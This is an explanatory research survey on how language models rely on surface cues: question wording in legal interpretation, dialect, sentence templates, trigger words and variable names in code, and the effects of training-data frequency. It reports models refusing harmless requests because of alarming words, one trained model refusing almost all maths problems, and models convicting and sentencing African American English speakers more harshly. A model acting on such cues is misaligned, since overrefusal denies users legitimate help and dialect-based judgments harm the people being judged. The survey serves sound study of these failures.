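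GPT-4 was also much more consistent than one would expect from the headline figure, giving the same judgment in at least seven of the nine forms on 125 scenarios (91%). The remaining inconsistency is still a problem in court, where a party could try several wordings and show the judge only the one that helped. The instruction-trained Llama-70B was far more sensitive to wording. The share of scenarios it judged to be covered shifted by 46 percentage points between "agree that he is covered" and "agree that he is not covered".

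Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with more than 1,300 US English speakers who had judged the same scenarios. With the plain yes-or-no question, GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always predicting "covered". The 83% somewhat overstates GPT-4's accuracy, because the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered".

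In one scenario, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people agreed. GPT-4 may have matched the story to a typical claim for a leaking bath and overlooked the paint. However, the wording of the question partly explains its answer, because the question was about the meaning of "internal source", and a bathtub plausibly is one.

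These experiments were meant to test Judge Newsom's claim about the value of reading so much text, so they mostly used models with little training beyond text prediction. Newer systems are more consistent. Purushothama and colleagues report that a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and others found GPT-5 relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, though its answers still didn't track human judgments well. The stability figures also showed that consistent answers weren't necessarily correct.

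### Do people disagree even more?

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) disputes the sceptical reading of this research. It reports that models from different families reach similar results across settings and prompt variations, and that people disagree with each other much more than the models do. It also cites a test in which people and models judged contested statements, such as the claim that a taco is a sandwich. The typical person's answers were 21 to 23 points from the human average, compared with 19.7 for GPT-4.1 and 22.9 for Claude Opus 4.1.

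This is a fair reply to anyone who would prefer one judge's intuition to a model's answer. It is less persuasive as an argument against using a survey, the obvious way to find out what ordinary people think. Averaging the answers of 30 people who each miss by about 22 points would reduce the typical miss to around 22/√30, or 4 points. Agreement between models isn't strong evidence of accuracy, because models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. In the study of split appeal decisions, the three models agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time but with the courts only about half the time.

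### Irrelevant wording and material facts

People without a lawyer rarely describe their problem in legal terms. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks*, a 2026 study, took questions from LegalBench, a standard set of legal tasks, and presented each in its original expert wording, in calm everyday language, and in a distressed rewrite of the calm version. Comparing the calm and distressed versions separates the effect of emotion from that of plain language, which the medical studies of tone couldn't always do.

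The effects in three frontier models varied by model and area of law, and at least one model was almost unaffected. A single figure for "the effect of wording" would hide these differences. A model wrote the distressed versions, so a lawyer would need to check them for lost or added facts.

Stability alone is a poor goal, because a model that convicts every defendant never changes its answer. *Which Changes Matter?* therefore uses two measures:

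invariance = share of answers that stay the same after an irrelevant change

change alignment = share of answers that differ after a material change

The model that always convicts scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. One that picks "guilty" or "not guilty" at random scores about 50% on both. The second measure counts any change as a success, even a switch from theft to murder when the new facts point to fraud, so the framework separately checks whether the model chose the correct statute.

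The researchers report that existing legal models are systematically sensitive to irrelevant variations and often confuse related offences. Their test material includes 8,000 short criminal cases with controlled changes. Some pairs of offences, such as theft and fraud, look alike but have different legal requirements, much like drugs with similar names and different effects.

### Predicting judgments from case files

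Programs that predict court decisions can rely on clues that correlate with the outcome but are legally irrelevant. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022), Santosh and colleagues identified such clues in case files with the help of legal experts. Some of these clues came from how the collection had been put together. When the researchers trained the program to rely less on them, the passages it used matched the experts' choices better.

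This is the same fault as in the X-ray program that recognised the hospital. It is especially likely when a program uses a court's published account of the facts, because the court may describe them in a way that fits its decision. The program can then predict the judgment from the court's phrasing, which isn't available to anyone predicting the outcome before the case is decided.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, a small 2026 study, examined the legal reasoning behind GPT-5.4's forecasts of cases from the same court under several prompting strategies. The reasoning scored far from ideal, and human evaluators graded it more strictly than language models did. This gap suggests that automatic grading may overrate legal argument that merely sounds right. The study doesn't show that GPT-5.4 used incidental wording, since poor reasoning can have many causes.

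### Dialect, verdicts and sentences

The wording of a statement can also reveal something about the speaker. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Nature, 2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues used pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in Standard American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race. They compared the probabilities that five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, gave to different descriptions of the speaker and different decisions about them.

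In one test, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant of an unspecified crime, with only the defendant's text as evidence. They chose conviction for 68.7% of the African American English texts and 62.1% of the others. In a second test, the defendant had committed murder and the models had to choose between life imprisonment and death. They chose death for 27.7% of the African American English texts and 22.8% of the others.

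Neither version of the text contained any evidence about the crime, so the model had to guess, and the experiment shows that the dialect affected its guess. The experiment can't show how large the effect would be in a real case file, where hundreds of pages of evidence might outweigh the dialect or create more opportunities for it to affect the model's decision.

Stating the defendant's race would not have revealed the problem. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models described African Americans more positively when the prompt named their race, but produced negative judgments when only the dialect implied it. The gap was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were further trained on human feedback.

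Newer models still treat the dialects differently. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) had 19 models rate texts in both dialects. Every model rated the African American English texts as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated, each by a statistically significant margin. The evidence was weaker for more serious judgments. Sixteen models rated the writers as less intelligent, but the difference was significant in only 11, and the average gap was less than a quarter of the gap for professional tone.

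*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models on housing decisions and, as a control, measured how much their scores moved after a trivial change, such as replacing "the person who likes red" with "the person who likes blue". Dialect had only modestly larger effects than these changes did. This comparison is more informative than the p-values because, with 582,400 observations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. For negative descriptions of tenants, the average penalty for African American English was 0.032, with a standard deviation of 0.885.

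These newer experiments support the claim that dialect still affects models' judgments of people, but they don't reproduce the courtroom results because none of them tested verdicts or sentencing.

### Is dialect a cue of form or a stand-in for race?

Dialect is a feature of form, because the paired texts differ in grammar and spelling but keep the same meaning. Yet it doesn't quite fit the definition of a surface-form heuristic. The affix -cillin usually indicates a penicillin, but "I be" is not a useful guide to guilt. A model that convicts more often after reading "I be" has learned an association from text about people, and using that association would be wrong even if it made some predictions more accurate.

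The models could be reacting to the grammar itself, or inferring the speaker's race and applying a stereotype. The ratings of professional tone fit the first explanation fairly well, since many style guides treat non-standard grammar as informal. Harsher verdicts and lower ratings of intelligence are harder to explain that way. In the housing experiment, another dialect produced a larger effect than African American English, so at least some of the penalty isn't specific to one group.

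*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) warns against reducing the results to dialect features alone. Listeners have long judged the language of Black Americans through assumptions about status and competence, and those judgments enter training data through text that people write. On this view, dialect and race overlap as explanations, since people look down on the grammar partly because of who uses it. A model could then treat Black defendants worse without representing their race.

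An experiment could separate the explanations by varying dialect and stated race independently. Each text would appear in both dialects, and the prompt would describe the speaker as Black, as white, or without mentioning race. If the model uses dialect only to infer race, the penalty should disappear once the prompt states the race. If the penalty persists for speakers described as white, the model is reacting at least partly to the grammar. The design would need to account for models trained to avoid overt bias, because stating a race might make them more cautious about every answer.

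## Sentence patterns, trigger words and variable names

Grammar can affect a model's answer even when it reveals nothing about the speaker, because certain sentence patterns tend to appear with certain topics in training text. A single alarming word can make a model refuse a harmless request. The names programmers choose in their code can affect how a model interprets a program's behavior.

### When a sentence pattern suggests the subject

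"Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and a past participle, and "When was Mozart born?" has the same pattern. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, call such a recurring sequence of parts of speech a syntactic template. A template can become tied to a subject area if it is much more common there than in the text as a whole:

P(template | subject area) ≫ P(template)

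Suppose a template appears in 40% of geography questions but 2% of all questions, and 4% of all questions are about geography. Then 80% of the questions with that template are about geography (0.40 × 0.04 / 0.02 = 0.80). A model can reduce its loss by guessing the subject from the template, but the guess fails when someone uses the same template to ask about something else.

In the paper's main example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" It gives the same answer to "Where is Paris undefined?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same parts of speech as the first question but no meaning. The example can't show that the sentence pattern matters, because the word "Paris" alone might be enough to produce "France".

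To separate the two, Shaib and colleagues took facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in, and gave each kind of fact its own template. They kept the wording vague, as in "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples, then tested each fact in its usual template and in one from another subject area. The table shows how often the instruction-trained versions answered correctly, first with the usual template and then with the other area's template.

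| Wording | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

With the usual template, the models scored 0.90 to 0.94 on the first three kinds of wording, even when antonyms changed the meaning. With another area's template, they scored 0.40 to 0.56. The models therefore weren't relying only on memorised facts, such as that Paris goes with France, because changing the template would then have made no difference. The largest model's score on the original wording fell slightly more than the smallest model's, so size didn't solve the problem.

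The results for random words don't fit this explanation well. Those sentences keep the parts of speech but not the original words, so they isolate the template better than the other versions do. If the template alone were enough, the models should have scored well on them, but they scored 0.13 to 0.24, no better than with another area's template. The answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is therefore not typical of these models. They may have learned to recognise particular phrases, which the synonym and antonym versions partly preserve.

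The vague wording also makes it hard to call the lower scores errors. A film can have "a fundamental association" with its director, its composer or its genre, and the sentence doesn't specify which one the model should name. The training set had about two examples for each subject. Where those examples required different facts, only the template and its stock phrases indicated which fact to give. The experiment shows that a model can learn to use these clues, but not that it would follow them when the question clearly asks for something else.

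### Mixed results in finished models

Outsiders rarely know which templates went with which subjects in a finished model's training. Shaib and colleagues therefore used tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions, and sorted the templates by results. If a model answered an item correctly with a template, that template counted as familiar for the item, and if not, as unfamiliar. They then reworded the templates and tested the model again. These are the scores with synonyms, for familiar and then unfamiliar templates:

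| Model | Judging the sentiment of tweets | Judging whether one sentence implies another |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.61 → 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.44 → 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.84 → 0.81 |

Llama-4-Maverick's score hardly changed on either task when the rewording used synonyms. But on the tweets, it fell from 0.67 to 0.22 with antonyms and rose from 0.50 to 0.67 with paraphrases. The tweet scores may come from very few prompts, because all four for familiar templates are multiples of one sixth and all four for unfamiliar templates are multiples of one ninth.

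The sorting could also produce a gap. A model that got an item right with one wording will probably get it right again when a synonym replaces a word or two, and a model that got it wrong will probably repeat the mistake. The gap therefore shows that wording matters, but it could appear even if the model hadn't associated the template with a subject. Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative, because OLMo was the only model they could confirm had trained on these tasks. They didn't test any reasoning models.

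They also found that the same dependence on templates weakened some models' refusals of harmful requests.

### Harmless requests with alarming words

Someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer process wants to close a program. A model that refuses has probably reacted to the word "kill". Researchers call this overrefusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) describes two older tests built to measure it. XSTest is a hand-written set of safe prompts with unsafe-looking cues, and OR-Bench extends the idea to 80,000 prompts.

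Training can cause overrefusal because harmful requests contain many harmless words. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video. A model that learns to refuse this request may also associate refusal with "Can you help me" and "create a video".

They demonstrated this on a version of Llama 3 with most of its refusals removed. They trained it to refuse harmful requests, mixing in either about 22,000 ordinary instructions or 248 harmless requests made by removing the harmful part from the training examples. The table shows how often the model refused harmless prompts.

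| Training | Hard prompts from OR-Bench | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.83% | 0% |
| Refusals and ordinary instructions | 99.85% | 95.75% |
| Refusals and matched harmless requests | 59.21% | 0.99% |

The second version refused almost every school maths problem, which alarming words can't explain, so it had learned to refuse far too broadly. The matched examples corrected most of this, but the model still refused more than half of the OR-Bench prompts.

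They also tested whether such refusals depend on wording or content. For example, one harmful training request was about breaking into a filing cabinet, and its harmless counterpart asked how to open one legally. After training, the model refused 71.4% of these harmless counterparts, up from 3.6% before. Rewording them while keeping the same objects and actions barely changed the rate (70.6%). The rate fell to 45.4% only when the rewording dropped some of those details, for example by asking about obtaining documents from an office. These refusals therefore seem to depend more on what the request describes than on its exact words.

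Zhang and colleagues found that single words can also affect whether a model refuses a prompt. They took harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model refused and replaced one influential word in each with a synonym. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight small open models, including several from the Qwen3.5 family. Replacing an uninfluential word changed the rate by at most 2 points. So a single word explains some refusals, though probably not most.

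They also added unrelated alarming words, mainly sexual terms and slurs, to harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost always answered. The refusal rate was 37 points higher than with neutral words. This is weaker evidence of a surface-form heuristic, because adding a word can change the request. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the extra word as part of what the user wanted. A person might also be unsure what to make of a slur at the end of a question.

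No fixed list of trigger words would work for every model or prompt. "Bomb" ranked above 97% of the vocabulary when added to prompts that Qwen3.5-4B already tended to refuse, but above only 70% when added to prompts the model normally answered. The rankings also differed considerably between models.

The older tests now seem mostly too easy for the largest models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran them in August 2026 on six models, including Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and describes the results as "close to saturated". But developers have had years to train models on prompts like those in XSTest, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a model will correctly handle an alarming word the test doesn't contain.

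### Why renaming code is a clean test

Programmers choose names for their variables and functions, but the computer doesn't use the meaning of those names. These three Python functions do the same thing to any number:

```
def add_tax(price): return price * 1.2
def func0(var0): return var0 * 1.2
def count_words(text): return text * 1.2
```

The first has helpful names, the second neutral ones and the third misleading ones. If a model describes the third as counting words, it has relied on the name instead of the code.

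In the medical experiments, physicians had to judge whether two messages meant the same thing, and they could disagree. Code doesn't require this judgment because, under the rules of the programming language, replacing a local name everywhere it occurs can't change what the program does, provided the new name doesn't clash with another. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, used a program to confirm that each pair of versions was identical apart from the names. They excluded names that other software might look up, because changing those can break a program.

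The test is clean only if the question is about what the code does, because names also record what the programmer intended, which the instructions alone may not reveal. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a program for the game Minesweeper. The model recognised the game with the original names, but with neutral names it described the code line by line and never identified the game. Across a set of such programs, GPT-4o's summary score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. Part of that loss is legitimate, because a human reader would also use the information in the names.

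### Do models trust the name or the code?

Shen and colleagues separated the effect of misleading names from the effect of missing information. They put names from an unrelated program into the code, then asked models to choose between a description of the code and a description of the program the names came from. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
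|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

The last three models lost almost no accuracy with neutral names, so they could identify the right description from the rest of the code. But when the names were misleading, they followed the names instead and were wrong on 21% to 27% of the items.

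All four models are old. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which misleading landmarks in code gave programmers a false first impression. Programmers may correct that impression as they read on, but the study didn't test them on the same items, so we can't tell how often they would.

In another test, the models had to finish incomplete functions. Misleading names lowered their scores by 17% to 34% of the original values. Relying on names is less clearly an error here, because an incomplete function doesn't fully determine what the finished one should do, so a sensible programmer would also use the names.

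The effect largely disappeared when three models had to identify a variable's data type, such as a number or a list, in 317 cases where nearby code made the type clear. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. So models don't always rely on a name over the code, and they seem least likely to do so when the evidence in the code is nearby and easy to use.

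### Predicting what a program will print

A program's output depends only on its instructions and input, so names should be irrelevant to predicting it. In an example from *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026), a model given a method called "binomialCoefficient" used the textbook formula instead of tracing the code. It got the right answer because the method did what its name implied. If the method had contained a bug, the formula would have given the wrong output.

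Le and colleagues tested output prediction on 96 programs from coding competitions, using several kinds of new names. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Original | Neutral | Look-alike | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 75.5 |

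Look-alike names, which are nearly identical strings of characters, lowered scores the most for every model. They have no misleading meaning, but they make the variables hard to tell apart. Misleading names hardly affected GPT-4o. The lower scores therefore seem to come more from difficulty in tracking the variables than from relying on what the names suggest.

Memorised answers may explain another part of the loss. Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model still gave the output for the old inputs. GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names, five times with look-alike names and twice with misleading ones. This suggests familiar names can help a model recall a stored answer, though the counts are small.

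### Finding security flaws

A model that relies on names could overlook a flaw in a function whose name sounds safe. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) cites six studies that found worse detection after changes that preserve the program's behaviour, such as renaming.

The effect is small in some newer models. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Johnson, Fomina and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a public set of more than 2,000 Java programs before and after renaming variables, methods and classes. Each model was scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of its warnings that are correct) with recall (the share of real flaws it finds).

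| Model | F1, original names | F1, after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| o3-mini | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Johnson and colleagues report no significance test, so a change of 0.01 may be due to chance. GPT-5's recall fell from 0.98 to 0.96, which means the share of flaws it missed roughly doubled, from 2% to 4%. They also report no results for names chosen to make unsafe code look safe, which would be a harder test.

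Repairing a flaw may depend more on variable names, at least in older specialised systems. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) renamed the variables in ten pieces of flawed code that such systems had repaired correctly. In its printed example, the system VulMaster had added the right safety check to code with a variable called "plenbytes". When the variable was renamed "nbytes", VulMaster inserted an irrelevant function call and left the flaw in place. One example can't give a failure rate, but it shows that a correct repair can depend on a single name.

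*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to reconstruct deliberately obscured code and found that the model kept names that were plausible but wrong. The model may have understood the code and kept the names only to avoid changing more than necessary, but they could still mislead the next person who reads the code.

Text outside the program can affect the verdict too. In an example from *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), a model changed its security verdict on identical code because of the accompanying text. According to the paper, commercial review tools routinely send models such text, including the programmer's description of the change.

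### What each kind of error costs

The three cues differ in how reliable they are and in how easily a user would notice a mistake.

| Cue | How good a guide it normally is | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence template | Can suggest the subject, but seldom settles the answer | An answer to a different question |
| Alarming word | Common in harmful requests, but also in many harmless ones | A refusal of legitimate help |
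| Name in code | Usually good, because programmers try to choose descriptive names | A false belief about the program, or a missed flaw |

A mistaken refusal is the easiest error to notice, because the user knows what she meant and can rephrase the question. It can still be serious. A parent trying to find out whether a child is in danger might ask what dose of a painkiller would kill a toddler, and a refusal would waste time. An answer to the wrong question is also easy to notice when the question is about Paris, but much harder when the user doesn't know the subject.

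When a model wrongly trusts a name in the code, the mistake may go unnoticed the longest, because the name misleads the human reviewer too. Running the program will expose many false beliefs about what it does, but a security flaw can go undetected because the program may work perfectly until someone gives it an input that the tests never tried.

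## Evidence from training data and from inside the model

Most of the experiments described so far tested how changing a question affects a model's answer. OLMo allows more direct tests because its developer, Ai2, publishes the training text, the model's weights (its internal numbers) and checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training. Ai2 says Mo and colleagues chose OLMo for this openness. They searched the training text to see how often each drug's name appears, altered the model's internal states to see which ones affect an answer, and used the checkpoints to see when the model learned to link a name with a drug class. Many developers publish only the weights, so outsiders can examine a model's internal states but can't search its training text.

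### How often each drug name appears

Mo and colleagues counted the occurrences of all 653 real drug names in OLMo's training text:

| Occurrences | Drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 5.67% |
| 1 to 99 | 85 | 13.0% |
| 100 to 9,999 | 289 | 44.3% |
| 10,000 to 999,999 | 214 | 32.8% |
| 1 million or more | 28 | 4.3% |

The 37 drugs in the top row are real, but their names, like the made-up name dimicillin, appear rarely or never in OLMo's training data. Unless that data discusses a drug under another name, such as a brand name, a correct answer about it has to come from the form of the name or from the question.

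The researchers then used rank correlations to compare the counts with each drug's affix, stem and holistic scores. A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 when one ranking tends neither to rise nor to fall as the other rises.

| Score | Multiple choice (269 drugs) | Open-ended (319 drugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Affix | −0.21 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Stem | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.22 |
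| Holistic | 0.17 | 0.19 |

In multiple choice, OLMo tended to depend more on the ending of a drug's name when the drug was rare. In both the multiple-choice and open-ended tasks, it tended to depend more on the whole name when the drug was common. These tendencies are weak. The multiple-choice correlation between frequency and affix score is −0.21, so frequency accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the affix scores' ranks. Sampling error alone gives that correlation a 95% range of roughly −0.32 to −0.09. The range for the open-ended affix score is about −0.17 to 0.05, so a weak link may exist, but the data don't establish one.

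The correlations also depend on one another, because the scores for each drug add up to 1. If the affix score falls, at least one of the others has to rise.

The way the scores are calculated could also produce a correlation. Common drugs tend to get a higher probability for the right answer, and each score is divided by a total signal that includes that probability. When Mo and colleagues adjusted for this probability, the multiple-choice affix correlation became slightly stronger, at −0.26, and the holistic correlations were 0.18 and 0.17. General familiarity with the drug therefore doesn't explain the pattern.

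Ai2's summary states the result more broadly, saying that the rarer a drug was in training, the more the answers appeared to depend on its affix. This is weakly true of the multiple-choice task, but in the open-ended task only the stem score clearly fell with frequency. The calculation also leaves out the drugs with no reliable signal, which were more than half of the total.

The analysis counts drug names but not affixes. A rare beta-blocker and a rare drug with an obscure affix may appear equally often, but the model has had far more chances to learn what -olol means than what the obscure affix means. An analysis that included both counts could show whether the rarity of the drug or the familiarity of the affix matters more.

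### Older evidence on frequency

Studies of earlier models found much larger frequency effects. Those models are obsolete, so their scores are of historical interest, but the study designs help interpret the drug counts.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, studied factual questions such as where the poet Dante was born. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, here Dante and Florence. The accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of such documents went from 10 to 10,000.

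Questions about rare facts might be harder for other reasons, so Kandpal and colleagues tested for a causal effect. They deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of a text collection, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse than one trained on the full collection on questions that had lost many documents. It also trained for 30% fewer steps, which probably lowered its scores a little, but the experiment is still good evidence that the documents mattered.

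They also found that when the subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning only one of them no longer predicted accuracy. Mo and colleagues used this simpler kind of count, which includes every mention of antazoline, whether or not the text describes it as an antihistamine. It may therefore understate the effect of exposure to the relevant facts.

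Frequency in the training data can also affect tasks that don't require recalling facts. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J on arithmetic. The model was over 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23, which is less common in its training text. With two worked examples in the prompt, the accuracy gap between the most common 10% of numbers and the least common 10% was 77.6 points for multiplication and 16.8 for addition.

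The whole gap can't be attributed to frequency, because many common numbers are round and may be easier to multiply for that reason. The gap also nearly vanished when GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires appending a zero. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the model could generalise because the task is so simple. An affix in a drug's name offers a similarly simple rule, which would let a model classify a drug that rarely appears in its training text.

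*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied whether models can tell when one statement implies another. Sprinting implies running, but not the reverse. Specific words such as "sprint" tend to be rarer than general ones such as "run", so the relative frequency of two words is a useful clue to which one implies the other.

The researchers tested whether models use this clue even when it is uninformative by pairing statements at random and replacing the names in them with placeholders. LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to accept a false implication when the first statement used the rarer wording. The frequencies came from Google's collection of digitised books, so they only approximate those in the models' training text.

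In another test, common names made the models worse. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the true implications with their original names, 66.5% with rare names substituted, and 55.3% with common ones. McKenna and colleagues conclude that the more a model has read about something, the worse it is at drawing new inferences about it. So frequent exposure may help a model recall a fact about a drug but make it less reliable at reasoning from a leaflet in the prompt. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a formal account of this type of error, in which the model follows a frequent association from training although the prompt supports a rarer one.

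### Counting facts instead of names

More recent studies have tried to count the training examples a model could have learned from, rather than every appearance of a word. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) studied abbreviations used in hospital notes. An abbreviation can have several meanings ("CA" can mean cancer or California), so they used GPT-4o to check samples of documents and estimated how many documents use each abbreviation in its clinical sense. Models tended to be more accurate on abbreviations with higher estimates.

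The estimates also show that terms doctors use routinely can be very rare in a model's training text. "AVSS", which means no fever and stable vital signs, appears 10,766 times in a collection of discharge notes but in only about 12 documents in Dolma, the collection used to train an early OLMo model. "GBM", for the brain cancer glioblastoma, appears less often in the notes, 1,824 times, but in about 204,000 Dolma documents.

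Jia and colleagues tested 100 such terms. The early OLMo explained 54% of them correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet explained 96%. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's training text, so outsiders can't tell whether the terms appeared more often in it or Claude needed fewer examples to learn them.

Researchers can measure exposure more exactly by planting invented facts in the training text and controlling how often each one appears. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), the accuracy of small models rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures to a fact and levelled off at around 1,000. Studies of natural text suggest much slower learning, possibly because they count documents that mention the subject without stating the fact. For example, a price list that includes antazoline adds to the drug's count even though it contains no information about how the drug works.

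The count also depends on which names it includes. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how often a text refers to something from how often it uses a particular name for it. For example, "acetaminophen" could be fairly rare in a text that often calls the drug paracetamol or Tylenol, and an exact search for "acetaminophen" would miss those references.

Frequency also matters when developers train a finished model further. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that how often the original training text mentioned a subject was the strongest predictor of whether a model learned new facts about it. The models learned little or nothing about rare subjects, and their gains on common ones faded as training continued. This may help explain why Meditron3, despite its extra medical training, had no more holistic drugs in the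 multiple-choice test than the model it came from.

Two other results from 2026 suggest that frequency doesn't explain every difference. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), models were on average 0.159 more accurate on less rare diseases than on ultra-rare ones. Among diseases with similar counts in the training text, the gap was still 0.151, so most of it must come from something those counts don't measure.

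*MemoReason* (2026) tested a reasoning version of OLMo on questions about 100 documents, before and after replacing the names in them with fictitious ones. If exposure strengthens a model's memory for facts, accuracy should fall most for documents whose names are common in the training data. The study found no clear link between the average count of a document's names and the change in accuracy (correlation −0.103, 95% range −0.252 to 0.028). That average is a crude measure, however, and the result doesn't rule out an effect of exposure.

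### Changing the frequencies themselves

Correlations can't rule out that common names differ from rare ones in some other way that matters. To address this, Chan, Huang and colleagues trained small models on texts with different name frequencies (*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, 2026). They asked the models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is larger, but OLMo-2's training text mentions France about 212 million times and Brazil about 67 million, so a model that picks the more familiar name gets the question wrong. Picking the more familiar name often gives the right answer, though, because larger countries tend to have more mentions (a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales).

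The researchers tracked which of three features best predicted the models' choices as training progressed. The best predictor was frequency at first, then position, with the models favouring whichever country the question named first, or whichever it named last. The countries' true sizes became the best predictor only later. This sequence appeared when worked comparisons made up 0.1% of the training text. With 0.01% or less, the models never progressed beyond position, and with 1% they moved directly from frequency to the correct method.

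To test whether frequency itself caused the first phase, they selected text that mentioned all the countries about equally often. The models then relied on frequency much less, and hardly at all when the worked comparisons were balanced too. The models also learned the correct method sooner. With the usual uneven frequencies, the models were still more accurate late in training when the right answer was the more common name.

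This is stronger causal evidence than any correlation, though it comes from models with only 163 million parameters. Chan and colleagues found the same order in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, but some phases were missing for some tasks and sizes. A similar experiment on drug names could measure how many mentions a model needs before it learns an exception. It would add invented drugs to the training text, vary how often each one appears, and give some of them an effect that contradicts their affix.

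### Activation patching on one drug name

Counts describe what a model could have learned. To find where an affix affects the answer inside the model, Mo and colleagues used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another. For dimicillin, it works like this:

1. Ask the model what dimicillin is, with the usual four options, and save its internal state at every token in every layer.
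2. Ask the same question about its nonsense counterpart, dimiglimto, and note the probability of the penicillin definition.
3. Repeat the dimiglimto run, but at one token in one layer, replace the internal state with the one saved from the dimicillin run. Let the model finish as usual.
4. Note how much the probability of the penicillin definition has changed, then do the same for every other token and layer.

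Suppose the probability is 0.70 for dimicillin and 0.10 for dimiglimto, and a patch raises the second probability to 0.45. The copied state has then restored 0.35 of the 0.60 difference, so it carries information that affects the answer. If the probability stays at 0.10, copying that state alone had no effect.

Mo and colleagues kept only sets of names that split into the same number of tokens, because the states have to line up. They also required the real drug's name to have a probability at least 0.1 higher than the nonsense name. This left 168 cases covering 56 affixes.

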